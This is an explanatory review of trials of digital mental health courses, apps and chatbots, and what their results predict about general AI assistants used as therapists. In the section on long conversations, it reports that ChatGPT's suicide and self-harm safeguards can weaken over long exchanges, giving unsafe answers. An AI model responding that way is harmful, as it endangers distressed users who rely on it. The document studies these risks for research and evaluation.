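# What digital mental health trials predict about general assistants used as therapists

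## What the trials measure and why they bear on general assistants

Digital mental health interventions are courses, apps and chatbots that offer psychological help through a phone or computer. Researchers have tested them in randomised trials for about two decades, mostly for depression and anxiety. General assistants are AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that companies built for any task, but people began using them for psychological help too. Gawel (2026) reported in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help.

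Few trials have directly tested general assistants used as therapists. Most of the evidence about distressed people using software on their own comes from older trials of digital mental health tools, so predictions about general assistants depend on how far those results apply to software that wasn't designed as a treatment.

### The tools

An unguided programme is a self-help course that a person works through alone. An early example is MoodGYM, a website for people with depression. Its five modules teach cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice and test the thoughts and habits that keep their mood low. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* (Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues, 2018) defines self-guided internet CBT as treatment without professional support for the therapeutic content. A course with a technical helpdesk therefore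 still counts as unguided, and four of the trials pooled in the paper had one.

A guided programme adds support from a person, though usually only a little. In the trials analysed in *Efficacy of computer- and/or internet-based cognitive-behavioral guided self-management for depression in adults*, participants received up to ten minutes of guidance a week, often by email or telephone. A single trial can include both guided and unguided treatment. Klein and colleagues, whose data Karyotaki and colleagues used, gave therapeutic support to participants with moderate depression but not to those with mild symptoms.

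Therapy chatbots, which deliver support through conversation, can be scripted or generative. A scripted chatbot, such as the original Woebot, chooses among lines that people wrote in advance. In a generative one, a language model composes each reply. The distinction matters for safety because a script leaves little room for unpredictable and harmful output, as *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* points out. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes Therabot, from Dartmouth College, as the first generative mental health chatbot with clinical results in a published trial.

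Developers can also narrow that room in a generative chatbot. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared scripted and generative versions of Woebot in 160 adults. In the generative version, software screened all messages between the user and the language model. It kept any user message that suggested danger from reaching the model and offered helplines, steered off-topic users back to the exercise, and checked each reply against a list of banned words before the user saw it.

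A general assistant has its own safeguards but no exercise to steer users back to. Kuta (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, asked one group of participants only to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for at least ten minutes.

### How to read a trial

People tend to look for help when they feel at their worst, and many would feel better a few weeks later without it. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that recovery looks like an effect of the tool. Randomly assigning who gets the tool makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them reflects the tool. Kuta randomly assigned adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ChatGPT, or a control group that only filled in questionnaires.

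A trial's measured effect can depend heavily on the control condition, which is what the control group receives. Common control conditions are a waiting list, usual care, no treatment, or a neutral activity that takes similar time. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 333 trials of therapies with human support. The average effect was 0.95 in trials with a waiting list and 0.63 in trials with usual care. Treated people improved by roughly similar amounts in both sets of trials, so the gap came mostly from the controls, who improved by 0.37 on a waiting list and 0.64 under usual care.

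It is unclear why people on waiting lists improve so little. Cuijpers and colleagues mention one suggestion, that they put off changing until their turn comes. Usual care can also include real treatment, which may explain some of the difference in improvement between people receiving it and those on waiting lists. Either way, a waiting list is a poor stand-in for the situation of someone who opens ChatGPT, since that person isn't waiting for anything. Trials that use another activity as the comparison are the hardest test, and *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* cites an earlier review in which such trials produced the smallest effects.

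Most of these trials measure symptoms by questionnaire. The PHQ-9 asks how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered a person in the past two weeks. Each is scored from 0 to 3, so totals range from 0 to 27. By convention, a score of 5 marks the start of mild symptoms, 10 of moderate, 15 of moderately severe and 20 of severe. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven questions and a maximum score of 21.

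An effect size (g or d) is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores (the standard deviation), which lets researchers compare trials that used different questionnaires. A positive value means people given the tool ended up better off, on average, than the controls. Researchers call 0.2 small and 0.5 moderate. PHQ-9 scores among Karyotaki and colleagues' participants had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so an effect of 0.25 in that group is about 1.4 points out of 27.

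A meta-analysis pools such results across trials. An individual participant data meta-analysis uses each person's records instead of published averages. Karyotaki and colleagues did this for 13 trials and 3,805 people, so they could count how many people got worse, which averages don't show.

Response is a yes-or-no outcome based on the change in a person's symptom score. Cuijpers and colleagues count a person as a responder if symptoms fall by at least half, and count people with missing results as non-responders. Other studies require a change too large to be measurement error. A fall from 20 to 12 on the PHQ-9 would meet only the second rule, because it is large but less than half. A fall from 8 to 4 meets the first rule but may not meet the second, because a change of four points could be measurement error.

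*The Law of Attrition* (Eysenbach, 2005) separates dropout, where a participant stops answering the researchers' questionnaires, from non-use, where the participant stops using the programme. In a trial of MoodGYM, researchers could still follow up about 75% of the programme group after six weeks, but only 22.5% of the group completed all five modules. They could follow up 89% of the control group. Uneven dropout like this can bias a result, because the people who left may be the ones the programme didn't help. Researchers usually estimate the missing scores from the scores they have, which works only if the people who left would have scored like comparable people who stayed.

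Careful trials also analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who never opened the programme. They therefore measure the effect of *offering* help. Someone already typing to an assistant is using the help, so the trial average may understate how much a steady user gains. Comparing only the people who finished would not fix this, since they probably differ from the rest in motivation and many other ways.

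Deterioration means a rise in symptoms larger than measurement error can readily explain. The usual yardstick is the reliable change index, which yields this threshold:

threshold = 1.96 × standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

Reliability is how closely two sets of scores agree when the same people fill in the questionnaire twice. Karyotaki and colleagues used a reliability of 0.84 for the PHQ-9. With their standard deviation of 5.4, the threshold is 1.96 × 5.4 × √0.32, or about 6 points. England's NHS Talking Therapies service uses the same threshold for the PHQ-9 and a threshold of 4 points for the GAD-7, according to *Blending low- and high-intensity cognitive–behavioural therapy in NHS Talking Therapies*.

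The index misses some people who get worse. A person who goes from 10 to 15 has moved from moderate to moderately severe depression but does not count as deteriorated. Someone who enters a trial at 22 or above cannot count as deteriorated at all, because the scale stops at 27. Measurement error alone will also cause about one person in 40 whose condition has not changed to be counted as deteriorated.

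An adverse event is any harmful event during a trial, whether or not the intervention caused it. This definition comes from drug regulation, as does that of a *serious* adverse event, which covers death, hospitalisation and disability (Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*). For psychological tools, Taher and colleagues add worsening symptoms, new symptoms and failure to improve, since a treatment that does nothing may keep a person from one that works.

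By definition, an adverse event can have any cause, so a count of them means little without a control group. In the trial in *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment*, 22.7% of the app users who answered at follow-up reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 24.4% among controls. A count of zero can also mislead. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* examined seven studies that reported no adverse events and found that all seven had recorded worsening, new symptoms or something similar under another name.

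### From an effect size to people helped

An effect size of 0.25 tells a prospective user very little. Furukawa and Leucht (2011), in *How to Obtain NNT from Cohen's d*, tested a formula that converts it into a number of people:

response with treatment = Φ(Φ⁻¹(control response) + effect size)

For a normal distribution (a bell curve), Φ converts a position, measured in standard deviations from the mean, into the share of people below it, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a position. Suppose 20% of controls respond. That share corresponds to a position 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. An effect of 0.25, close to the 0.27 for self-guided internet CBT in *Current state of scientific evidence on Internet-based interventions*, moves the position to 0.59 below the mean, which corresponds to a response rate of 27.7%.

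So the response rate rises from 20% to 27.7%, which means one extra person responds for every 13 who use the programme. Of those 13, two or three would have responded anyway and about nine do not respond.

The number of people a treatment helps depends partly on how many would recover unaided, so any estimate of that number should include the control group's response rate. With an effect size of 0.25, there is one extra responder for every 20 users if 10% of the control group responds, and one for every 10 if 40% does.

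The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and have the same spread in both groups. PHQ-9 scores often don't, because many people with mild symptoms score near zero by the end of a trial. Furukawa and Leucht checked the method against records of 4,278 patients in ten trials of antipsychotic drugs, and 35 of 36 converted figures fell within the margin of error of the observed ones. This is reassuring, but some of those margins were very wide (one ran from 4 to 50 patients per extra responder), and schizophrenia scales in drug trials are quite different from depression questionnaires filled in at home.

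### Carrying the results over to general assistants

General assistants used as therapists have little evidence of their own, so trials of unguided programmes are a reasonable place to start. With either tool, the person is alone with a screen, usually has the same complaints, and could fill in the same questionnaires. Some of what happens may also be similar. *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures* raises the possibility that assistants, though not designed for it, repeatedly validate feelings, name them and invite reflection, as a therapist would. The trial results therefore give a starting estimate, which needs adjusting for four differences.

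**Therapeutic content.** MoodGYM takes every user through the same lessons, and the trials tested those lessons. An assistant has no fixed content, so users could benefit less or more. They may get sympathy for weeks without ever reaching an exercise that helps. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which a chatbot was strong on empathy but inconsistent in fitting CBT techniques to the individual. However, an assistant can respond to a user's particular quarrel or sleepless night, where a course offers a general lesson. The risk of harm could also rise or fall. An assistant can give bad advice that no script would include, but it can also react when a user gets worse, which Karyotaki and colleagues note most unguided programmes do not do.

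Trials screen the people they admit, while a general assistant admits everyone. *The Generalizability of Randomized Controlled Trials of Self-Guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Lorenzo-Luaces, Johns and Keefe, 2018) reviewed 21 trials, of which 62% excluded people at significant risk of suicide, 57% excluded people with psychosis, and 71% required a minimum symptom score. Screening may affect the average benefit less than one would expect. People with few symptoms have little room to improve, so admitting them would lower the average, while severely ill people have more room to improve but may need more than software. The review found no measurable link between a trial's exclusions and its effect, but the estimate was imprecise. For suicide risk, the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.36, compared with an average effect of only 0.33.

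That analysis also measured symptoms, not rare harms. Harmful events will almost certainly be more common among unscreened users than in the trials, which excluded the people most likely to have them. Some of those events would have happened without the assistant, and trials that excluded this group cannot show whether assistants *cause* more harm in it.

The programmes that Karyotaki and colleagues pooled had between five and eleven modules, and Kuta called for nine sessions over three weeks, whereas an assistant is available at any hour for as long as the user likes. Users could benefit more if they practise more often and when they need to, but less if the conversations replace friends, sleep or treatment. Long conversations could also increase the risk of harm. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a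 conversation grows long, so that it might point to a hotline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm in long test conversations. It doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't tell how often the safeguards still fail. ChatGPT may also suggest a break after extended use, but users can ignore it.

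Kuta emailed participants twice a week to remind them of the study. Eysenbach thinks such contact helps explain why people in a MoodGYM trial used the program for longer than casual visitors to its website. An assistant's users get no such reminders, which should lower the benefit for anyone who needs them.

Trial staff can also notice when a participant gets worse. *Cognitive–behavioural therapy smartphone app for low mood and worry management* describes a planned app trial with female veterans in which researchers record a marked rise in suicidal thoughts, or a worsening to severe depression, within one working day and then send follow-up information. They check only at weeks 6 and 10, whereas an assistant can respond to an alarming message at once. So assistants' lack of follow-up probably increases harm, but less when a user describes a crisis than when a user gets worse without mentioning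 it.

Companies have begun to fill part of this gap. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative to be alerted. The contact gets a short alert if software and then a human reviewer judge that the user's talk of self-harm signals a serious safety concern. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour, which is faster than in the veterans' trial. But the user has to set up the feature beforehand, and the contact has to accept. It also covers only self-harm, so a user whose depression worsened over a winter, enough to raise their PHQ-9 score from 9 to 16, would not trigger an alert if they never mentioned self-harm.

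## Trials of unguided programmes: how much they help

On average, unguided programmes reduce symptoms of depression slightly. The effect size was 0.27 in pooled trials of internet courses and 0.28 in pooled trials of phone apps. The benefit a new user can expect depends on what they would otherwise have done and whether they do the exercises.

### Internet courses

In *Efficacy of Self-guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy...*, Karyotaki, Riper and colleagues (2017) looked for every randomised trial that compared self-guided internet CBT with a control condition in adults with symptoms of depression. They found 16 trials and obtained the participants' records from 13 of them, covering 3,876 people.

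People offered a course had 1.95 times the odds of responding, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.52 to 2.50. This means one extra person responded for every eight offered a course.

The odds ratio of 1.95 for response implies a larger benefit than the effect size of 0.27. If 20% of controls respond, an odds ratio of 1.95 means that 33% of people given the programme respond, or one extra responder for every 8 people, while an effect size of 0.27 converts to one for every 12. The two estimates can differ because response means halving a symptom score, which takes fewer points for someone who starts low. It seems safest to treat 8 and 12 as a range.

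Participants who completed more of their course had fewer symptoms at the end and were more likely to respond to treatment. People who were already improving may have found it easier to keep going, so this doesn't show that finishing the lessons helps.

None of the characteristics that Karyotaki, Riper and colleagues examined, such as age, sex and initial severity, changed the size of the benefit. So there is no sign that these courses help only people with mild depression. However, detecting a difference between subgroups takes far more data than detecting an average effect, so they could have missed some modest differences.

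### Phone apps

There is more evidence on apps, but it is messier. Linardon, Torous and colleagues pooled 176 randomised trials in *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps* (2024). The effect size was 0.28 for depression (33,567 people) and 0.26 for generalised anxiety (22,394 people). The paper converts these to one extra person helped for every 11.5 users for depression and every 12.4 for anxiety, which is what the formula gives if 20% of controls respond.

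Only 14% of these apps offered human guidance, according to The Mental Elf's *Apps for depression and anxiety*, an expert summary of the analysis. About half used CBT. Apps built specifically for depression had a larger effect on it (0.38), as did apps that used CBT or included a chatbot. These comparisons are between trials, so the apps with those features may also have differed in other ways.

A general assistant isn't built for any one diagnosis, so apps that treat depression and anxiety together are a closer match. *Transdiagnostic-focused apps for depression and anxiety* (Linardon, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) pooled 19 trials of such apps, with 5,165 participants in total, and again found small effects.

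Linardon and colleagues also found that people's final scores varied slightly less in the app groups than in the control groups. If apps helped some people a great deal and made many others worse, one would expect more variation in the app groups. But severe harm to one user in a thousand would hardly affect the variation, and scores can also bunch together as people improve and approach the bottom of the scale.

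The Mental Elf reports that only 6% of the trials behind the 0.28 figure met all five criteria for a low risk of bias, and 39% met two or fewer. The effect held up when Linardon and colleagues removed the small trials and those at higher risk of bias. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out bias in the better trials. Participants in those trials also rate their own symptoms, and unless the control group gets a convincing decoy app, they know whether they received the treatment.

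Goldberg, Lam and colleagues applied a stricter standard to 14 meta-analyses of phone-based interventions, covering 145 trials and 47,940 people. They found no "convincing" evidence that any of the interventions worked. A convincing result needed more than 1,000 participants, a very low probability of arising by chance, fairly consistent findings across trials and no sign that negative trials had gone unpublished. Eight of the 34 results met the first two requirements. The doubt is therefore more about consistency and unpublished trials than about whether people in the app groups did better on average.

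The app trials were also short. Most followed people for one to four weeks and nearly all the rest for five to twelve, according to Simply Psychology's *Efficacy of Mental Health Smartphone Apps for Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*. The effects were similar at different lengths of follow-up, but too few trials ran longer to show much about effects after three months.

### How the control condition changes the result

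Simply Psychology reports that about 60% of the app trials used an inactive control such as a waiting list, while 23% used a placebo app and 11% usual care. The average effect of 0.28 is therefore mostly the difference between having an app and having nothing new. National Elf Service's *Smartphone apps for depression* summarises an earlier analysis of 18 app trials, which found an effect on depression of 0.56 against inactive controls but only 0.22 when the control group also had something to do.

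Internet treatments also show smaller effects when the control group receives attention or an activity. In *Internet-delivered transdiagnostic psychological treatments for individuals with depression, anxiety or both*, the effect on depression was 0.52 in 43 comparisons with passive controls and 0.30 in ten comparisons with controls who received attention or an activity. For anxiety, the effects were 0.45 and 0.21. The smaller estimates are uncertain, since the interval around the 0.30 for depression runs from 0.07 to 0.53.

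In the same review, treated people's depression scores fell by 0.90 standard deviations from start to finish. A before-and-after comparison would therefore have made the treatments look three times as effective as they were against an active control.

Waiting-list trials can produce surprisingly large effects. *Efficacy of prescription-eligible digital health applications for depression and generalized anxiety disorder*, a review of apps that German doctors can prescribe, includes a trial in which an unguided version of the Selfapy course had an effect of 1.47 on depression. That is larger than the 0.95 average for waiting-list trials of therapies with human support. A course that people take up in ordinary life is unlikely to have an effect close to 1.47.

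### REEACT: the same kind of course in ordinary care

The REEACT trial tested what happens when family doctors offer such courses to their patients (Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015, *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care*). The researchers recruited 691 adults from 83 general practices in England. All scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9, and the average was about 17, which indicates moderately severe depression. Nearly three-quarters had been depressed before. The trial excluded people whose doctor knew them to be actively suicidal, and people with psychotic symptoms, postnatal depression or a recent bereavement.

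The UK's National Institute for Health Research commissioned the REEACT trial as an independent check on two courses, MoodGYM and Beating the Blues. Earlier trials by the courses' developers had found that both worked, and England's official treatment guidelines endorsed them. Everyone in REEACT kept their usual GP care. One group got only that, a second was also offered MoodGYM, and a third was also offered Beating the Blues, a commercial course of eight sessions of about 50 minutes each.

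Technicians phoned participants in the two course groups every week to encourage them and solve technical problems, but did not explain CBT in any detail or review homework. The therapeutic content was therefore unguided, though participants had more human contact than most app users.

After four months, 50% of the Beating the Blues group and 49% of the MoodGYM group were still depressed (scoring 10 or more), compared with 44% of those who received only usual care. After the researchers adjusted for initial differences, neither course differed clearly from usual care, with odds ratios for still being depressed of 1.19 (0.75 to 1.88) for Beating the Blues and 0.98 (0.62 to 1.56) for MoodGYM. About a quarter of the participants had dropped out by then, but counting all of them as depressed, or all as recovered, gave similar results.

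Later results were mixed. At 12 months the MoodGYM group scored 1.6 points lower on the PHQ-9 than the usual-care group, but by 24 months the difference was no longer clear. Beating the Blues showed no benefit for depression at any point. Gilbody and colleagues found the 12-month result hard to interpret, because benefits in other trials usually appear early and then fade. With two courses, three follow-ups and several questionnaires, one or two favourable results could also be due to chance.

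Gilbody and colleagues caution that their trial, which was designed to detect a rise in recovery from 60% to 75%, or about one extra recovery per seven people, was too small to rule out small benefits. The average scores are more informative than the recovery rates. At four months the effect size was −0.08 for Beating the Blues (upper end of the interval 0.12) and −0.01 for MoodGYM (upper end 0.19). Both upper ends are below the 0.27 from the pooled internet CBT trials. A very small benefit remains possible for these patients, but one as large as the pooled estimate looks unlikely.

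Gilbody and colleagues blame the courses' failure mainly on low use. Around 80% of those offered a course logged in at least once, but the median participant completed two of the eight sessions in Beating the Blues or one of the six in MoodGYM. Fewer than one in five of those who started a course finished it. The phone calls did little to change this. Staff typically tried to contact each person 13 times, and participants answered about three calls on average.

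Knowles, Lovell and colleagues (2015) interviewed 36 of the participants for *Patient experience of computerised therapy for depression in primary care*. Some said it was hard to keep logging on while depressed and they had wanted more clinical support. Some could not accept therapy without personal contact, while others liked the anonymity and flexibility.

Another possible explanation is that usual care was quite good. About four in five patients took medication for depression during the first year, and they saw their GP about seven times on average. The usual-care group's PHQ-9 scores fell from about 16 to around 9 in four months, which left less for a course to add. Also, 19% of that group said they had used some form of computerised CBT themselves. If all of them had benefited as much as people in the course groups, this would have hidden only about a quarter of the effect. Gilbody and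 colleagues also consider it an insufficient explanation.

REEACT could also have missed a benefit that had already faded, because MoodGYM takes six weeks and the first follow-up came at four months. Many of the trials with better results measured symptoms much sooner.

Gilbody and colleagues concluded that the NHS should reconsider routinely promoting and buying computerised CBT courses. Defenders of the courses can object that participants in the trial got too little support. Gilbody and colleagues agree that their result doesn't apply to courses with much more guidance. But they argue that the support matched or exceeded what many NHS services offered, so the trial was a fair test of the treatment patients would actually get.

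REEACT's problem with uptake may not carry over to general assistants, because people open ChatGPT by choice and don't have to begin a 50-minute lesson. However, if depressed people won't do exercises in a course designed around them, many users may also prefer just to talk when an assistant offers the same exercises.

### RESiLIENT: testing the skills separately

*Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression* (Furukawa, Tajika and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from RESiLIENT, a Japanese trial that tested which parts of CBT help. The trial covered 3,936 adults with some symptoms of depression, usually too mild for a diagnosis of major depression. Their average PHQ-9 score was 8, half the average in REEACT.

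The app taught five skills:

- behavioural activation, in which people plan and try out enjoyable activities
- cognitive restructuring, in which they look for alternatives to negative thoughts
- problem solving, in which they break a problem into steps and choose a solution
- assertion training, in which they practise saying what they want without hurting others
- behaviour therapy for insomnia, in which they keep a sleep diary and change their sleeping habits.

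The researchers randomly assigned people to one of 12 groups. Five groups learned a single skill, and four learned behavioural activation plus one other skill. The remaining three were control groups. One waited six weeks for treatment. Another read about exercise, nutrition and dental health in the app. The third, the self-check group, filled in the PHQ-9 every week and received encouraging emails but no lessons.

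This design avoids a weakness of the pooled comparisons, where trials with different control conditions may also differ in their participants or programmes. Here the same lessons faced three control conditions in one trial. The effects on depression after six weeks were:

| Skill taught | Against waiting list | Against health information | Against self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural activation | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
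| Insomnia therapy | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Assertion training | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Cognitive restructuring | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Problem solving | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

Every skill beat every control, but some effects were more than twice as large against one control as against another. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.14, so the ranking of the skills is less certain than it looks.

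The standardised effects also translate into fewer PHQ-9 points than they would in the pooled internet CBT trials, because this trial admitted people with a narrow range of symptoms. Its standard deviation was only about 3.5 points, compared with 5.4 in the pooled trials. People who learned behavioural activation, the most effective single skill, improved by 3.5 points, about one point more than those who only checked their symptoms with a weekly questionnaire and an email (2.5). Those who read health information improved by 1.8 points, and those on the waiting list by 1.3.

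The right control depends on the question. Furukawa and colleagues argue for health information when someone is deciding whether to do more than look after their general health, and for self-checks when the aim is to isolate what the lessons add. They advise against waiting lists as controls in trials meant to confirm that a treatment works.

The self-check result may partly be an artefact, however, because answering the same questionnaire every week might change how people answer it more than it changes how they feel. The self-check group did better than the health information group on the PHQ-9 but not on anxiety, sleep or wellbeing. Health information was the harder comparison on those other measures. Only behavioural activation and insomnia therapy, taught alone, beat it for anxiety, and no skill beat it for wellbeing.

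Retention was unusually high. At six weeks, 97% of participants completed the questionnaires. Of those taught a skill, 78% had finished the main lessons by week 10 and 84% by week 30. Furukawa and colleagues compare this with earlier figures of about 30% for unguided internet CBT and 68% for courses guided by a therapist.

The participants had some human contact. Before agreeing to join, each was invited to a Zoom session where staff explained the study. Coordinators then sent weekly template emails adapted to each person's progress, but were not allowed to offer therapeutic content. Participants also received small payments for completing questionnaires.

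The participants probably mattered at least as much as the emails. Nearly all had jobs, 72% had a university education, and none were seeing a mental health professional when they joined. Over 12,000 others had declined to take part. The lessons were also easier to fit into a day than REEACT's, since people usually opened the app for two to ten minutes at a time. The two trials differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference explains the gap between their results.

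### What the lessons add

A general assistant may teach none of these skills, so it is useful to know how much of a programme's benefit comes from its lessons and how much comes from asking users how they feel and encouraging them to continue.

Furukawa and colleagues estimated the effect of the lessons separately from that of the weekly questionnaires and emails by comparing all 12 groups, in an analysis they added after planning the trial. Relative to health information, the questionnaires and emails had an effect of 0.18 at six weeks. The lessons added between 0.16 for problem solving and 0.28 for behavioural activation, so they accounted for roughly half or slightly more of the short-term benefit in this trial.

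By week 26 the questionnaires and emails no longer had an effect, while the skills still had effects of 0.22 to 0.34, even though participants were using the app for only one to four minutes a month. Furukawa and colleagues interpret this to mean that once people have learned to plan activities or handle a sleepless night, they no longer need the app. Random assignment makes the lasting benefit credible, though the trial didn't directly show that people kept practising.

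The researchers also see their results as evidence against the "Dodo bird verdict", the view that all genuine psychotherapies work about equally well. They argue that if this view were right, it should make little difference which skill people learn or whether they learn one or two. The evidence that particular lessons matter is much weaker than the evidence that lessons add something to encouragement. At six weeks, two skills were no better than behavioural activation alone. At week 26, people who had learned two skills were ahead by only 0.08, and the interval for that difference almost reached zero.

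A conversation with an assistant also offers far more than a templated email and might help in ways that RESiLIENT's emails could not, so 0.18 is not an estimate of the effect of talking to an assistant. But if the benefit of conversation follows the same course as that of the emails and questionnaires, it could look reasonably large after six weeks and be gone after six months. A user who learns to apply a skill might keep more of the benefit while using the assistant less, so frequent use would be a poor measure of how much the assistant helps.

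## Trials that add human support

According to *IAPT and the internet*, the helper in a guided programme usually sends a weekly written message that comments on completed exercises, explains the next step and encourages the user to continue. On average, lessons with guidance lower depression scores slightly more than lessons alone, and people complete more of the course. The extra benefit is larger for people with severe depression, but it seems to disappear within six months.

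### Guided against unguided courses

Karyotaki, Ebert and colleagues (2018) pooled 24 trials of guided programmes in *Do guided internet-based interventions result in clinically relevant changes for patients with depression?* The odds of responding were 2.49 times as high for people offered a programme as for controls. A separate analysis of unguided courses found an odds ratio of 1.95. The two analyses defined response differently and covered different trials, so the gap could reflect differences in the patients or the control conditions as much as the guidance.

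Trials that randomly assign people to a guided or an unguided course avoid this problem, but there are few of them. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2021) combines the records of 9,751 people from 39 trials, only five of which compared the two directly. It therefore uses a network meta-analysis, which also draws on indirect comparisons.

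Guided and unguided courses can be compared indirectly if both were tested against the same control condition. In trials with a waiting list, guided courses lowered PHQ-9 scores by 3.3 points more than waiting did, and unguided courses by 2.5 points more, which implies an advantage of 0.8 points for guidance. Trials with usual care imply the same advantage, since guided courses lowered scores by 1.7 points more than usual care and unguided courses by 0.9. In trials that compared the two directly, the advantage was 0.6 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.6. The network meta-analysis combines the direct and indirect estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

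The indirect estimate is reliable only if the trials are alike in other ways that affect the result. For example, if trials of guided courses had recruited people who respond better to any treatment, it would overstate the benefit of guidance. Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues found no such systematic differences in what they could check, and the direct and indirect results agreed.

After treatment, the network's estimate of the advantage was 0.8 points (0.2 to 1.4). That is an effect size of about 0.15, using the standard deviation of 5.4 points from the earlier analysis of unguided courses. Six months after people joined, the advantage was 0.1 points (−0.3 to 0.6), and after 12 months it was zero (−0.5 to 0.4). Only eight trials contributed to each later result, but the trials were large, so a lasting average advantage of a whole point looks unlikely.

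At six months, people offered guided or unguided courses were still about one point better off than those in usual care, so the advantage of guidance didn't disappear because everyone relapsed. Guidance may speed up improvement more than it increases the total improvement, although people in the unguided groups could also have caught up by finding other help.

The average also hides a difference between people with mild and severe depression. The researchers used the individual records to predict results for four invented patients. The table shows how many PHQ-9 points lower each would score after treatment:

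| Starting score | Unguided course instead of usual care | Guided course instead of usual care | Guided instead of unguided course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 (0.8 to 3.6) |
| 14 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 (0.1 to 1.7) |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 (−0.7 to 1.2) |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 (−1.5 to 1.1) |

The patient who starts at 25 is an unemployed single woman of 35 with severe depression. An unguided course would leave her about one point better off than usual care, and a guided course about three. The patient who starts at 8, a man of 65 with mild symptoms who is in a relationship, would gain about one point from either course. The patients also differ in age, sex and employment, but starting severity had the most influence on how much guidance helped.

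The unguided course has a benefit of about one point in every row, so severe depression doesn't seem to stop it from working. But severely depressed people miss the most benefit when they work without guidance. The estimate of what guidance adds for mild depression is uncertain, and its interval includes a benefit of about one point.

Response rates follow the same pattern. Overall, 48% of people in guided courses responded, compared with 37% in unguided ones. Among people with moderate depression the rates were 46% and 39%, and among those with moderately severe depression they were 55% and 40%.

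People in guided courses also completed more of the programme, an average of 76%, compared with 54% in unguided courses. These averages come from different trials with different participants, so they don't isolate the effect of guidance.

### Which parts of a course and its support matter

"Guided" covers everything from a lay helper's reminder to a therapist's detailed comments on homework. The Canadian depression guideline, *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, warns that studies usually group all of these together. "Unguided" is used just as loosely, and the network counted REEACT as a trial of unguided courses despite its weekly phone calls.

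In *Dismantling, optimising, and personalising internet cognitive behavioural therapy for depression*, Furukawa, Suganuma and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how much each component of treatment changed the final PHQ-9 score. They coded the treatment and control groups of 76 trials for 17 components, including the skills taught, automated reminders, encouragement from a person, and guidance on the therapeutic content. They assumed that the effects add up, so that a skill has the same effect whatever else the course contains.

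Behavioural activation looked most helpful, lowering scores by 1.8 points (0.8 to 2.9). Insomnia therapy had an equally large estimate, but it appeared in only four groups and its interval included zero. Cognitive restructuring had no detectable effect. Relaxation seemed to make results worse by 1.2 points (0.2 to 2.3). The researchers suggest it may work against behavioural activation, or feel unpleasant to people who are already flat and under-aroused.

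The later RESiLIENT trial supports the component analysis's results for behavioural activation and insomnia therapy, but not its result for cognitive restructuring, which helped participants in RESiLIENT. RESiLIENT tested each skill directly, whereas the component analysis estimated the skills' effects from courses that differed in many ways. Its finding on relaxation has the same weakness, and RESiLIENT didn't test relaxation.

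No form of support had a clear effect on symptoms. The estimated reduction in scores was 0.3 points for encouragement, whether from a person or automated, and zero for guidance on the therapeutic content. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so guidance on content could still account for the whole 0.8-point advantage in the network analysis.

The effect on completion was clearer. Across 15 trials, the odds of dropping out were 0.32 times as high when courses combined human and automated encouragement as when they had neither. Dropping out usually meant completing less than 80% of the course. If 40% of people would drop out without any encouragement, this implies that about 18% would drop out with both kinds. The interval around that estimate is wide, from 8% to 38%.

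The component analysis also raises the possibility that guided courses do better partly because of what they teach. Relaxation featured in 48% of the programmes with neither human encouragement nor guidance, but in only 20% of those with both. If relaxation makes outcomes 1.2 points worse, this difference would account for about 0.3 points of the 0.8-point advantage of guided courses. This is a rough estimate because the two analyses cover overlapping but different sets of trials.

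### Trials that varied the support

More recent evidence also points to a small benefit from human support. *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled 12 direct comparisons of guided and unguided self-help. Guidance had an effect of 0.26 (0.13 to 0.39), and the results were consistent across trials. Direct comparisons are stronger evidence than indirect ones, though eating disorders may respond differently from depression.

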